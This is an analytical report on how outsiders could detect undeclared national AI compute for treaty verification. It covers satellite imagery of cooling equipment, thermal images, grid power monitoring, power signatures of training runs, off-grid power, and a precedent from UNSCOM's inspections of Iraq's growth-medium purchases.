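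This is encouraging for finding scientific computers, whose users need publications to advance their careers, but much less so for finding a military AI cluster, whose users may not publish at all. The Sunway machine was also modest by current AI standards, since a few thousand H100s have a similar theoretical 16-bit speed. The gap in the TOP500 affects other statistics too. CAICT's 2021 estimate of the world's supercomputing power relied mainly on that list, so repeating its method now would miss some of China's largest machines.

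Exaggeration probably distorts the announced totals more than concealment does. Local officials competing for investment gain from large planned figures, and the national targets reward growth. Concealment is more likely to affect particular facts, such as the brand of chip, the customer's name or the existence of a sensitive site. An official can easily exaggerate a centre's exaFLOPS while hiding its use of smuggled chips.

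Overstatements and omissions can't be relied on to cancel out. If local governments overstated their capacity by 300 EFLOPS and the army left out a 100-EFLOPS cluster, the national total would still be 200 EFLOPS too high. A checker who compared that total with chip sales would search for chips that didn't exist.

### Who runs "sovereign" data centres elsewhere

Companies also run many of the "sovereign" data centres that governments promote outside China. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026), a review led by a researcher at the think tank RAND, examined 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States. The researchers searched country by country for data centres, supercomputers and computing clouds, and recorded each one's operator. An operator could be a firm that ran the building or one that provided cloud services from it.

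| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|
| American companies | 18% | 48% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% |
| Domestic operators, excluding American and Chinese ones | 10% | 11% |
| Other foreign operators | 12% | Close to zero |
| None identified | 53% | 36% |

Commercial operators make an inspector's job easier because they keep billing records for each customer and must obey the laws of their home country as well as those of the host. Richardson and colleagues point out that operators could therefore keep records and help verify what AI companies do. If the operator is American, an inspector who couldn't get an answer from the host government could ask the US government to approach the company, although the host might forbid the company to reply.

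This works less well for the most sensitive machines. Nearly all the projects described as supercomputers were public or public-private, while ordinary data centres were most often private. There may therefore be no company to ask about a supercomputer.

The 36 percent of investment without a known operator could also include a lot of state-run computing, though some of it belongs to planned projects whose owners hadn't yet announced an operator. The review's coverage of China is especially thin, and Richardson and colleagues say that some countries deliberately underreport sensitive projects. In their data, projects operated by Chinese companies account for about 0 percent of the investment in AI projects, yet IDC valued China's AI computing market at $19 billion for 2024.

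## What satellites can and cannot identify

A government can withhold statistics and forbid companies to answer questions, but it can't easily stop another country's satellites from photographing its buildings. Arms-control treaties call such methods "national technical means", a state's own ways of observing another without its consent. Private researchers now do something similar with commercial images, and can often tell whether a site contains a large data centre. It is harder for them to establish whether the building holds AI chips, and they can learn almost nothing from images about who uses the chips.

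### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, which has to leave the building. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, modern AI data centres need so much cooling equipment that most of it stands outside or on the roof. Analysts look for rectangular cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation nearby. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three. Chinese substations are often indoors, although their cables still come out of the building.

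To count the fans, an analyst needs images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at about ten metres a pixel, are good enough only to show cleared land and new buildings. Epoch AI then works from the image to the chips:

1. Identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans.
2. Estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
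3. Convert the heat into electricity.
4. Work out which chips the owner probably uses, and divide the electricity by the power each chip needs.

The third step uses this formula:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power used by the computers alone. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI calculates facility power at peak load by multiplying IT power by a facility factor, normally 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

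At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the site listed the towers' water flow, which works out to about 212 MW.

Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what it estimates, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as a power estimate based on a known number of chips, its model's results were 77 to 118 percent of that figure. This isn't an independent test, because Epoch AI had tuned the model using the same figures. Its further analysis suggests that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

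The example company's 100,000 H100s would need about 145 MW of IT power under Epoch AI's current method. This is more than the 128 MW calculated earlier because it adds 14 percent for equipment outside the AI servers. An analyst who estimated 145 MW from an image could be fairly confident that the site had room for 71,000 to 140,000 H100s. If the error were a factor of two, the range would be 50,000 to 200,000.

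That calculation also assumes that the analyst knows the chips are H100s. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, has 946 MW of IT power and 1.1 million H100e, according to Epoch AI. At the same ratio, a 145 MW site would have about 170,000 H100e. When Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a company has installed, it infers them from its estimates of what that company has bought, but it has no such estimates for armies.

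### How much of the method depends on published documents

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its catalogue covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Coverage was about 15 percent when the catalogue launched a year earlier. The 96 sites now listed can draw a total of 19.6 gigawatts, well above New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

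This is a remarkable result for a small research group using mostly public sources. But most of the sites are in the United States, where companies announce projects and local governments often put permits online. Epoch AI is adding foreign sites, and in November 2026 it published a report on Huawei's Horinger data centre in China. The 46 percent figure is still little help in estimating how many unannounced sites the same methods would find.

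The search usually begins with a written source. For example, The New York Times alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. Analysts then looked through images of the right county, noticed a large area of cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Analysts can also find sites by accident, at least when they are already looking in a likely place. While looking for one of Meta's data centres in an Ohio business park, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. A military site might have no news story to start the search and no similar building for comparison.

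Permits provide details that are hard to get from satellite images. An analyst can count backup generators in a good image but can't read their power ratings, while an air-quality permit typically gives both the number and the ratings. Even with the ratings, an analyst can underestimate a site's power demand, because the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup power than they need at full load.

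Companies also volunteer information. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes notes in which Epoch AI concluded that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were running at Colossus 2. The analysts based this partly on batteries and turbines that looked finished, and partly on "earlier tweets from Elon Musk". Most militaries are unlikely to disclose this kind of information.

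Having several sources makes mistakes easier to catch. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of the power needed per building, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, its analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW. That was implausible for a building of that size, and they later learned what the equipment was. At a military site, an analyst might have only the cooling estimate, and a smaller mistake of the same kind could easily go unnoticed.

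The model doesn't work for some buildings. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

### Testing company claims at Ajman and Memphis

Satellite images are especially good for checking a specific claim about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of two sites with what companies and a utility said about them.

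The first site is a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder, Khazna, announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the day before confirms it. In April 2025 Khazna said that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows the foundations unfinished. The visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the report acknowledges. It also first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026.

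Satellite images of xAI's original Colossus site in Memphis show three substations. The local utility had published the capacities of two of them, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third looked about as big as the 150 MW one, so an analyst could infer a similar capacity. The utility later confirmed that it would supply another 150 MW, for a total of 300 MW. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW. The substation estimate was more precise largely because the utility had already published the capacity of a similar one nearby.

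Images can also expose a breach of the rules, as they did in Memphis. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but photographs from April 2025 showed 35. After complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The April photographs were taken from a hired aeroplane, although satellite images could have shown the turbines too. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a state can refuse to let aircraft fly over its territory. A state could also keep out drones, whose footage Epoch AI sometimes uses to identify cooling equipment.

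### Finding a site without an address

Researchers disagree about how well satellites can find unannounced data centres. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to this, because even very large data centres can look too generic to identify without a known location. Koopmanschap and Barten, however, say that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW, which they equate to about 10,000 H100 equivalents.

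Koopmanschap and Barten's main evidence is a test of a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres. The program found every facility above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). They don't give the number of larger facilities or the rate of false alarms, and they acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis.

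The missing facility counts matter because a perfect score is stronger evidence when the sample is larger. If the sample had only ten large facilities, a program that misses a quarter of such sites would still have about a 6 percent chance of finding all ten. With 100, a perfect score would be convincing evidence of a low miss rate for sites like those in the sample.

False alarms could be a bigger problem in a real search. Suppose a checker scans a million large buildings, 1,000 of which are data centres above 10 MW. A program that finds all 1,000 but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other buildings will produce about 10,000 false alarms, ten for every real data centre. Human analysts could dismiss many of them, but that takes time and expensive high-resolution images. Searching only a country's known military bases would be much easier, but it would work only if the data centre is on one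 of them.

In the newer *Infra-Bench CLS*, Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues (2026) trained several AI models to sort free satellite images with ten-metre resolution into ten kinds of infrastructure, including airports, power plants and data centres. The best model had an F1 score of 77.6 percent on data centres. F1 is high only if a model finds most of the real examples and is usually right when it labels an image as one.

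The result is impressive for such coarse images, but the task was easier than searching for data centres. Each picture was already centred on a piece of infrastructure that volunteers had marked on OpenStreetMap, a public map. The models didn't have to distinguish data centres from warehouses, shopping centres and ordinary factories. They also did badly at telling types of substation apart, scoring no higher than 39 percent on either of the two main types. Analysts who want to use substations as a clue will therefore need sharper images.

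Koopmanschap and Barten also compare the cooling equipment that sites of different sizes need. Their assessment, which takes account of other detection methods as well as satellites, is roughly as follows:

| Size | Approximate power | Typical cooling equipment | Without deliberate concealment | With deliberate concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 100 MW | Large cooling plant | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but cannot be ruled out |
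| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Mostly detectable | Cannot be ruled out |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as at a hospital or hotel | Much harder to detect | Harder still |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Not feasible from images | Not feasible from images |

Cooling explains the steep drop below 10,000 H100e. Among American commercial buildings, 43 percent of those larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A 10 MW computing site needs only about 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers beside it would look unusual. A million small buildings would still include 30,000 with towers at that rate, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect a data centre's tall, ground-mounted towers to look different from the smaller rooftop units on some ordinary buildings. A 1,000 H100e site has no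 cooling towers, and a 100 H100e site fits in a 12-metre container.

Many ordinary AI data centres are below the 10 MW threshold. At Koopmanschap and Barten's conversion rate, the operating centres on Strider and SCSP's map of China average about 4 MW, slightly more than the largest site Clymer's program missed. If the Chinese owners had published nothing, satellites might have missed many of these centres.

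The table's right-hand column is the least certain. Koopmanschap and Barten say that researchers have studied active concealment too little to know its limits, and that intelligence agencies may have undisclosed abilities. Underground and underwater sites could be harder to see from above, though *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) describes underwater sites as comparatively unlikely.

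The table will also become outdated as chips improve. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the Omaha site had about 199,000 H100e and 237 MW of IT power in September 2026. Epoch AI projects 904,000 H100e and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Computing capacity per megawatt would rise 2.7-fold, so 100,000 H100e would need about 44 MW instead of 119 MW. A site just under the 10 MW threshold could then hold almost 23,000 H100e.

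Better algorithms would shrink the building further, because developers could get the same result with less computing. If algorithms halved the computing needed over those two years, a project that took 119 MW in 2026 would take only 22 MW in 2028. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect hidden sites to become harder to find, even if nobody gets better at hiding them. A treaty that sets its limits in H100e would need to lower them repeatedly to keep covering the same capabilities.

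### Whether the site is running

In an ordinary satellite photograph, a finished data centre looks much the same whether its servers are busy, switched off or not yet installed. Cars in the car park show only that staff are probably there. This is a serious limitation in China, where many new data centres may be idle.

Thermal images can help distinguish a working data centre from a warehouse, which warms and cools with the weather. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly and the cooling system keeps removing their heat.

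SatVu (2025), a British company that sells thermal satellite images, released a 3.5-metre-resolution image of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas. It advertised the image as revealing activity inside the building, although the image shows heat from equipment such as cooling systems and substations. SatVu says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that its images can show which units are under load and when a site starts operating, often days or weeks before any announcement.

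These are a vendor's claims, and SatVu supports them with an example rather than a measured error rate. Its promise of monitoring "regardless of weather" is too strong because thick cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light. But the basic idea is sound, and the supply of images is improving. SatVu launched another satellite in March 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful heat signatures from buildings and equipment to be visible at that resolution, though it left the study of thermal images to future research.

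A checker would benefit most from a series of thermal images showing a supposedly idle site giving off heat month after month. The owner would then have to explain what was running. A single cool image would be weaker evidence of inactivity, because the operator might have paused the machines for maintenance. Estimating megawatts reliably from the heat would require tests at sites with known power use, and electricity records could provide a separate check.

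### AI chips and their users

The Rockdale data centre is a bitcoin mine. Its chips use a lot of electricity and produce a lot of heat but are useless for AI. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, and that it may sometimes be hard to tell data centres from other industrial buildings.

A building is more likely to house AI compute if it is new and has an unusual amount of cooling for its size. Epoch AI mostly limits its catalogue to sites that began operating in 2024 or later, because they are more likely to be designed for AI. Images taken during construction may also show the planned layout of the server racks on the foundations, which could help an analyst estimate capacity. However, a satellite has to capture the layout before the roof goes on, and the images won't show which chips arrive later.

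At commercial sites, knowing the owner is often enough to identify the kind of computing inside. A new Google data centre with hundreds of megawatts of cooling very probably contains Google's own AI chips. The same cooling equipment on a military base could serve AI, ordinary data storage, codebreaking or weapons simulations. Even if the base does have AI chips, a satellite image doesn't show whether they are training a new model or analysing drone footage.

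It is even harder to establish who uses the chips. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks this as speculative, even though Google owns the chips and DeepMind is its own AI laboratory. Cloud companies often keep their rental agreements secret. If an intelligence agency rented a fifth of the chips in a commercial building, the fans, generators and substations would look the same.

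Baker and colleagues expect satellite images to be especially useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. An inspector inside the building could identify the chips from their labels, but would still need the operator's records to find out who had been using them.

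## Electricity as evidence of undeclared compute

Power companies meter their customers, including many sites too small to stand out in a satellite image. With trustworthy readings from a whole grid, a checker could in some cases find a site with as few as 16 chips. But when a government owns both the grid and the hidden chips, the checker has to ask that government for the readings.

### Energy balance and steady loads

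An energy balance is a check that the power entering part of a grid equals the metered power leaving it plus known losses. Any difference is unexplained:

unexplained power = power in − total on customers' meters − expected losses

Suppose 6,000 kilowatts (kW) enters a feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to its customers. The customers' meters add up to 5,800 kW, and engineers expect the wires and transformers to lose 170 kW as heat. The remaining 30 kW goes to somebody who isn't paying for it.

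This method finds only power that bypasses the meters. If a hidden data centre is metered and billed, its consumption appears on both sides of the calculation and cancels out. The checker then has to look at how the customer's power use varies over time. Engineers describe this with the load factor, which is average load divided by peak load. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5 because it closes at night. An AI training site's is close to 1, because chips are expensive and running them only half the time would mean buying twice as many to do the same work.

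### Finding a site with 16 chips

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) applies both methods to very small sites. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters below 16 H100e unregistered. Developers can now split a training run among small groups of chips that exchange results only occasionally, so a cheat might try to assemble a large run from many unregistered sites.

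Parshall assumes that H100 servers run at about 80 percent of their rated 1.28 kW a chip and adds 60 percent for cooling. This comes to 1.6 kW a chip, close to the 1.66 kW the example company's H100s use at full load. Sixteen chips then use about 26 kW, as much as 20 American households.

A home using that much electricity would be obvious. Sacramento's utility has reportedly referred customers averaging 3.8 kW to the police as possible cannabis growers. Commercial buildings are a more plausible hiding place. Using a federal survey, Parshall estimates that 943,000 of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kW. But few use power as steadily as an AI site. In a sample of 796 metered buildings, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month.

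Parshall concludes that a site on its own meter is almost always easy to identify. This seems right, although the sample is weaker than it looks. It consists mostly of university and public buildings, and only those averaging at least 50 kW, about twice the load of the site in question. If the same share of the 943,000 buildings had such steady loads as in the sample, inspectors would have about 7,000 addresses to visit, which would be a lot of work but possible.

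Parshall also examined whether a meter further up the grid would register a 16-chip site switching on, using recordings from the campus grid of the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Two meters on either side of a transformer agreed to within about 0.02 percent of the load, so the instruments were easily precise enough. Ordinary equipment was a bigger problem. At a meter carrying about 1 megawatt (MW), it made the load jump by 30 to 53 kW about once a day, more than the 26 kW that the AI site would add.

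Power use varied less at night. A 26 kW step was then seven to eight times the usual variation, but only 1.3 to 1.4 times the largest ordinary step in about five nights. At a second site, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the step wouldn't have stood out even at night.

An energy balance removes much of this background. After Parshall subtracted the campus buildings' meter readings from the incoming supply, 26 kW was five to seven times the remaining variation, even by day. But the largest ordinary step each day was still 19 to 24 kW, only slightly below 26 kW, so false alarms would be hard to avoid. One false alarm a day on each of the roughly 200,000 feeders in the United States would add up to about six million a month.

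The Caltech calculation also includes a fixed allowance of about 77 kW for losses and any steady unmetered load, which is as much power as three 16-chip sites would use. A site that was already running when monitoring began would be part of the allowance, and would show up only when it stopped or restarted.

### Random visits to larger customers

A 16-chip site is harder to find if it shares a meter with a much larger customer. Parshall assumes that the extra load goes unnoticed if the host uses at least about 128 kW, five times as much as the site. Roughly 235,000 American commercial and industrial sites are large enough. Inspectors would have to visit some of them at random.

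The calculation imagines a secret training run of 10²⁶ operations, which would take about 2,100 H100s two years. That means 131 sites with 16 chips each. The number of visits needed is:

visits = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] ÷ d

N is the number of candidate hosts, S is the number of hidden sites, g is the desired chance of finding at least one, and d is the chance that a visit to a host with a hidden site detects it. With N = 235,000, S = 131, g = 0.95 and d = 1, inspectors would need to visit about 2.26 percent of the hosts. That is about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year for two years.

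The number is low because the inspectors need to find only one of the 131 sites. Each site has a 97.7 percent chance of escaping a visit, but the chance that all 131 escape is about 5 percent. For comparison, OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

| Operations in the secret run | Hidden 16-chip sites | Visits a year if every visit to a guilty host succeeds | Visits a year if half succeed |
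|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 | 534 |

These figures hold only if the inspectors know how large each hidden site is. If they don't, the 10²⁶ run requires about 6,750 visits a year. Grid data must also expose every hidden site whose host is too small to conceal it. Parshall tested a very simple screen for lasting rises in monthly consumption, and it missed 17 to 26 percent of such sites. Allowing for those misses roughly doubles the number of visits. If half the visits to hosts with hidden sites also failed, the total for the 10²⁶ run would be about 10,000 a year, still well within what a large inspectorate could manage.

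The results are encouraging for a government looking for private cheats on its own territory, but less so when the government is the suspect. A private group has to recruit more than a hundred hosts, any of whom might talk, while a state can order its own agencies to cooperate. Parshall also built the list of candidates from data on commercial buildings and factories, so inspectors using it could visit thousands of factories and still miss chips that an army had put on its bases.

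A successful visit would prove a violation but not reveal its size. If a state spread 100,000 H100s over 6,250 sites of 16 chips each, the same formula implies that inspectors would need only about 56 visits a year for a 95 percent chance of finding a site. That site would account for 16 chips, and inspectors would need documents, witnesses or many more visits to count the rest.

A single large site is harder to hide. Parshall calculates that about 20,000 H100s could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in two years and would average 32 MW. Under the five-to-one rule, only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to mask that load. A site with 100,000 H100s would need a host averaging more than 800 MW, which only a few plants, such as the largest aluminium smelters, would reach.

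### Stolen electricity in British Columbia

Utilities have already looked for thousands of hidden loads of about this size. In the Canadian province of British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year by the early 2010s. That is an average of 97 MW, enough for about 60,000 H100s. The stolen electricity equaled only 1.6 percent of what the provincial utility, BC Hydro, sold, and about a seventh of what it recorded as losses and its own use.

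Parshall estimates from police records of seized lamps that each grower who stole power used 20 to 32 kW for lighting. This implies 3,000 to 4,800 sites, or perhaps 1,200 to 1,700 if ventilation and cooling used as much power as an American model suggests. BC Hydro recorded only about 430 to 590 theft cases a year before it installed smart meters, which report a customer's use at least hourly.

The utility then built a system to compare the power on each feeder with the meter readings of the customers on that feeder. By the end of 2015, the system had 9,116 measurement points, mostly on equipment the utility already owned. The average feeder had about six of these points and 1,300 customer meters. When the numbers didn't match, investigators went out to look for theft.

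BC Hydro says its smart-meter programme cut electricity theft by more than 80 percent, though an opposition politician disputed the utility's figures at the time. Even if the figures are right, most of the drop can't be due to energy balance, because theft had been falling since 2012 and BC Hydro began adding the grid devices to its theft detection only in October 2014. Smart meters and analysis of individual transformers probably caused most of the early decline. Parshall says AI wrote the study's appendices, which contain most of these details and the Caltech tests.

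The case is good evidence that a determined utility can find loads the size of a 16-chip site. It is weaker evidence about a hidden government data centre, which has no need to steal electricity. BC Hydro and the province that owns it also wanted to catch the growers, whereas a government would not want its utility to expose a data centre it was hiding.

### Telling training from inference

Electricity can also help to check whether a declaration is correct. An owner might declare that a data centre only runs finished models for users (inference) while secretly training a new one. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes distinguishing training from inference by the rhythm of the site's power draw.

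During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results. Power use falls by about 30 percent during the pause, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second. Inference doesn't produce this regular cycle because users' requests start and finish at different times.

The beat isn't perfectly regular, since one slow or overheated chip can hold up all the others. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that scientists developed for sonar and later used to search for gravitational waves. It divides five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each piece. A program then looks for the best path through the results, allowing the beat to drift slowly:

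score = (total strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency) ÷ number of pieces

A high score means a steady or slowly drifting beat is present. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs when the operator wasn't trying to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. A simpler test that looked for one fixed frequency caught 98 percent when the beat was constant but only 23 percent when it drifted moderately.

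The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. Commercial meters typically record one total every 15 minutes, so a utility's billing data would be too coarse for this purpose.

Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways an operator might disguise training. Only one was often effective, hiding up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87 percent of the runs. In a small experiment with a real model, the disguise required 93 to 267 percent more compute to achieve the same result. That would be a heavy burden for a company, but a government might accept it if it believed the model was vital to its security.

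All these detection rates come from simulated power traces. The simulation of training uses published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the model of inference themselves and haven't compared it with readings from a real data centre. If real inference has stronger rhythms than their model assumes, the false-alarm rate could be much higher. Large batches of routine requests can produce a regular cycle, as can the chips' power controls. Energy storage equipment could also smooth out the signal before it reached the meter, and an owner might install it for ordinary engineering reasons.

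Power draw may also cycle more slowly in real training jobs than in the simulated ones. Parshall obtained recordings of three jobs run on small groups of chips, and their cycles lasted 10 to 16 seconds. The simulated search covered only cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. A verifier could widen the range by analysing longer stretches of data, but would have to retest the method. When Parshall added the recorded jobs to real readings from campus grids, a different detector found them in nearly every hour with some wiring arrangements and almost never with others.

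*Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) reports an older experiment that used real measurements throughout. A single sensor recorded the power use of a rack of 36 servers at Lawrence Berkeley while they ran 12 scientific programs. The software recognised particular programs with up to 97 percent precision (the share of its identifications that were correct), even when other programs were running. The servers used conventional processors, the laboratory cooperated, and nobody tried to disguise the programs. The experiment shows that power readings can reveal which programs are running, but not how well the method would work against a government trying to hide its computing.

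For a state data centre, the practical obstacle is access. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier owns the meter, chooses its specifications and can detect tampering, but a government that allowed this would already have admitted that the building exists. The method also can't identify whose training run it has found, so it would be of little use in a commercial cloud where an intelligence agency secretly trains a model alongside a company's permitted training.

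### When the state owns the meters

Parshall limits the main conclusion to a domestic case with trusted readings, and the study excludes off-grid power. Both assumptions may not hold for a military data centre.

Falsifying one meter is risky because the missing power should show up as a discrepancy further up the grid. But a state that owns the whole grid could alter the other readings to match, so a foreign inspector would have little reason to trust the numbers even if they were consistent. Independent readings would help, such as those a neighbouring country takes on a cross-border power line, though few would show how much power a single site uses.

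National totals are too imprecise to replace local readings. In Great Britain, the uncertainty in annual losses is about 0.15 to 0.3 percent of the electricity distributed, according to a report that Parshall cites. The same percentage of the roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours China uses each year would be 15 to 30 terawatt-hours, enough to run one to two million H100s for a year. The example cluster of 100,000 H100s would use about 1.5 terawatt-hours.

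Even a government that wants to find hidden loads on its own grid may struggle. When China cracked down on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, it ordered officials to analyse abnormal electricity use, and the state grid company in Sichuan flagged 26 projects for closure. But according to industry data, 22 percent of the world's Bitcoin mining was still in China that September. The grid companies may have missed many of the mines, or local officials may have known about them and done nothing. A foreign inspector relying on the same officials would face both risks.

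### Signals with and without consent

Without the state's help, an observer can still see power lines, substations, generating plants and some fuel deliveries. American analysts used power lines to study secret Soviet plants during the Cold War. These signals vary in what they can establish:

| Signal | What it can show | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Power lines and substations | The most power a site could receive | None |
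| Heat from a power plant | Whether the plant is running | None |
| Fuel arriving by road, rail or sea | Roughly how much power the site could generate | None, if the traffic is visible |
| Official electricity statistics | National or regional totals | None, but the state compiles them |
| Vibration and noise | Whether machinery is running at a suspected site | Sensors close to the site |
| Records from equipment suppliers | What power equipment an owner bought | The supplier's cooperation |
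| Customer and feeder meters | Steady or unmetered loads | The utility's cooperation, or espionage |
| Random inspections | Sites behind larger customers' meters | The right to enter |
| A fast meter at a declared site | A rhythm typical of training | The state's consent |

The signals that can be observed without consent mostly show how much power a site could draw, not how much it uses. A substation big enough for 200 MW may be supplying 50 MW, with the rest in reserve. A power plant's heat can show that it is generating electricity, but not where the electricity goes if the plant also supplies a town.

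None of the signals in the first three rows identifies AI. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that even a utility would find it hard to identify a steady 10 MW load as a data centre, because smelters, paper mills and chip factories also run continuously. Cryptocurrency mines do too, and the US government has identified 137 of them, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 MW.

Equipment suppliers could provide an independent check. Baker and colleagues note that data centres contain many specialised components besides AI chips, and that suppliers' documents could reveal undeclared sites. Large transformers and generators would be sensible to trace, especially if a foreign company made them. As with chips, these documents are less useful when the supplier answers to the same government as the buyer.

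Even with consent, matching a declared site's power use to its chips can be difficult. Scher and Thiergart warn of buildings that mix old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary servers. Many government computing centres probably contain such a mix.

### Off-grid power and military reactors

Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid generation a relatively straightforward way to defeat power monitoring at any scale. Off-grid generation may not look suspicious, since the American army already requires developers of data centres on its bases to generate their own power.

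Facilities that generate their own electricity leave other evidence. Parshall observes that American power producers report their output every month and that grid operators meter any electricity an industrial plant exports. A factory that diverted power to hidden chips would have to export less electricity or manufacture less. These records are useful when a private company owns the generator, but a military base may not publish any.

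Fuel is harder to conceal, at least for a large site. The example company's 100,000 H100s need about 166 MW at full load, including cooling. A diesel generator produces roughly 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity per litre, so the site would burn about a million litres a day, enough to fill 33 road tankers of 30,000 litres each. A site with 10,000 H100s would need only about three tankers a day, which might not look unusual at a busy base. Natural gas can arrive through a buried pipeline, in which case there are no deliveries to count.

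Scher and Thiergart conclude that a state might be able to generate substantial power covertly. They estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW for the servers, excluding cooling, and compare this with military reactors, which supply up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity on some aircraft carriers. A nuclear reactor can also run for years without new fuel.

By this comparison, a country that builds naval reactors could supply enough power, but the project might not stay secret. A carrier in port is one of the most closely watched objects in any navy, and a new reactor on land would take years to build. Reactors typically turn only about a third of their heat into electricity, so one supplying 166 MW would produce about 500 MW of heat, three times as much as the data centre alone. A thermal satellite would be more likely to detect that heat than the heat from the same chips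 on an ordinary grid connection, although a reactor by the sea could release much of its heat into the water.

As chips become more efficient, the same amount of computing needs a smaller power plant as well as a smaller building. If computing per watt improves 1.6-fold a year, the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, a reactor supplying 130 MW could run servers with about 400,000 H100e after three years without producing more heat.

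## Past attempts to check secret state programmes against records

There seems to be no public case of anyone finding a government's undeclared AI data centre by comparing records. The closest precedents are older programmes, mostly for nuclear or biological weapons, and one intelligence agency's data centre. In each of the four cases below, outsiders obtained a record of something the programme needed: nutrients, uranium, electricity or water. They differ in who held the record, what gap it exposed and what settled the matter.

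### Growth medium in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological weapons and created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to make sure it did. Iraq said it had never had biological weapons and admitted only to a small military research programme, in which ten people had studied three kinds of bacteria between 1986 and 1990.

Iraq's purchases were hard to reconcile with this story. According to UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), in 1988 a state import agency bought nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said it was for diagnostic tests in hospitals. But by Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. The order would have lasted almost two centuries, and the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five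 years.

The packaging also didn't suit hospitals, which normally buy growth medium in packs of a kilogram or less because it spoils soon after opening. This order came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The import agency had bought only a few types, all suitable for producing anthrax or botulinum, and none of those that hospitals use most. Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake, but the Health Ministry had kept placing its usual small orders, even for two types that the agency had bought by the tonne a few months earlier.

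Inspectors found 22 tonnes still in storage, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing medium to provincial hospitals and that rioters had destroyed all of it after the war, along with the paperwork. It claimed to have sent none to regions without riots. Iraq produced documents to support part of this account, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

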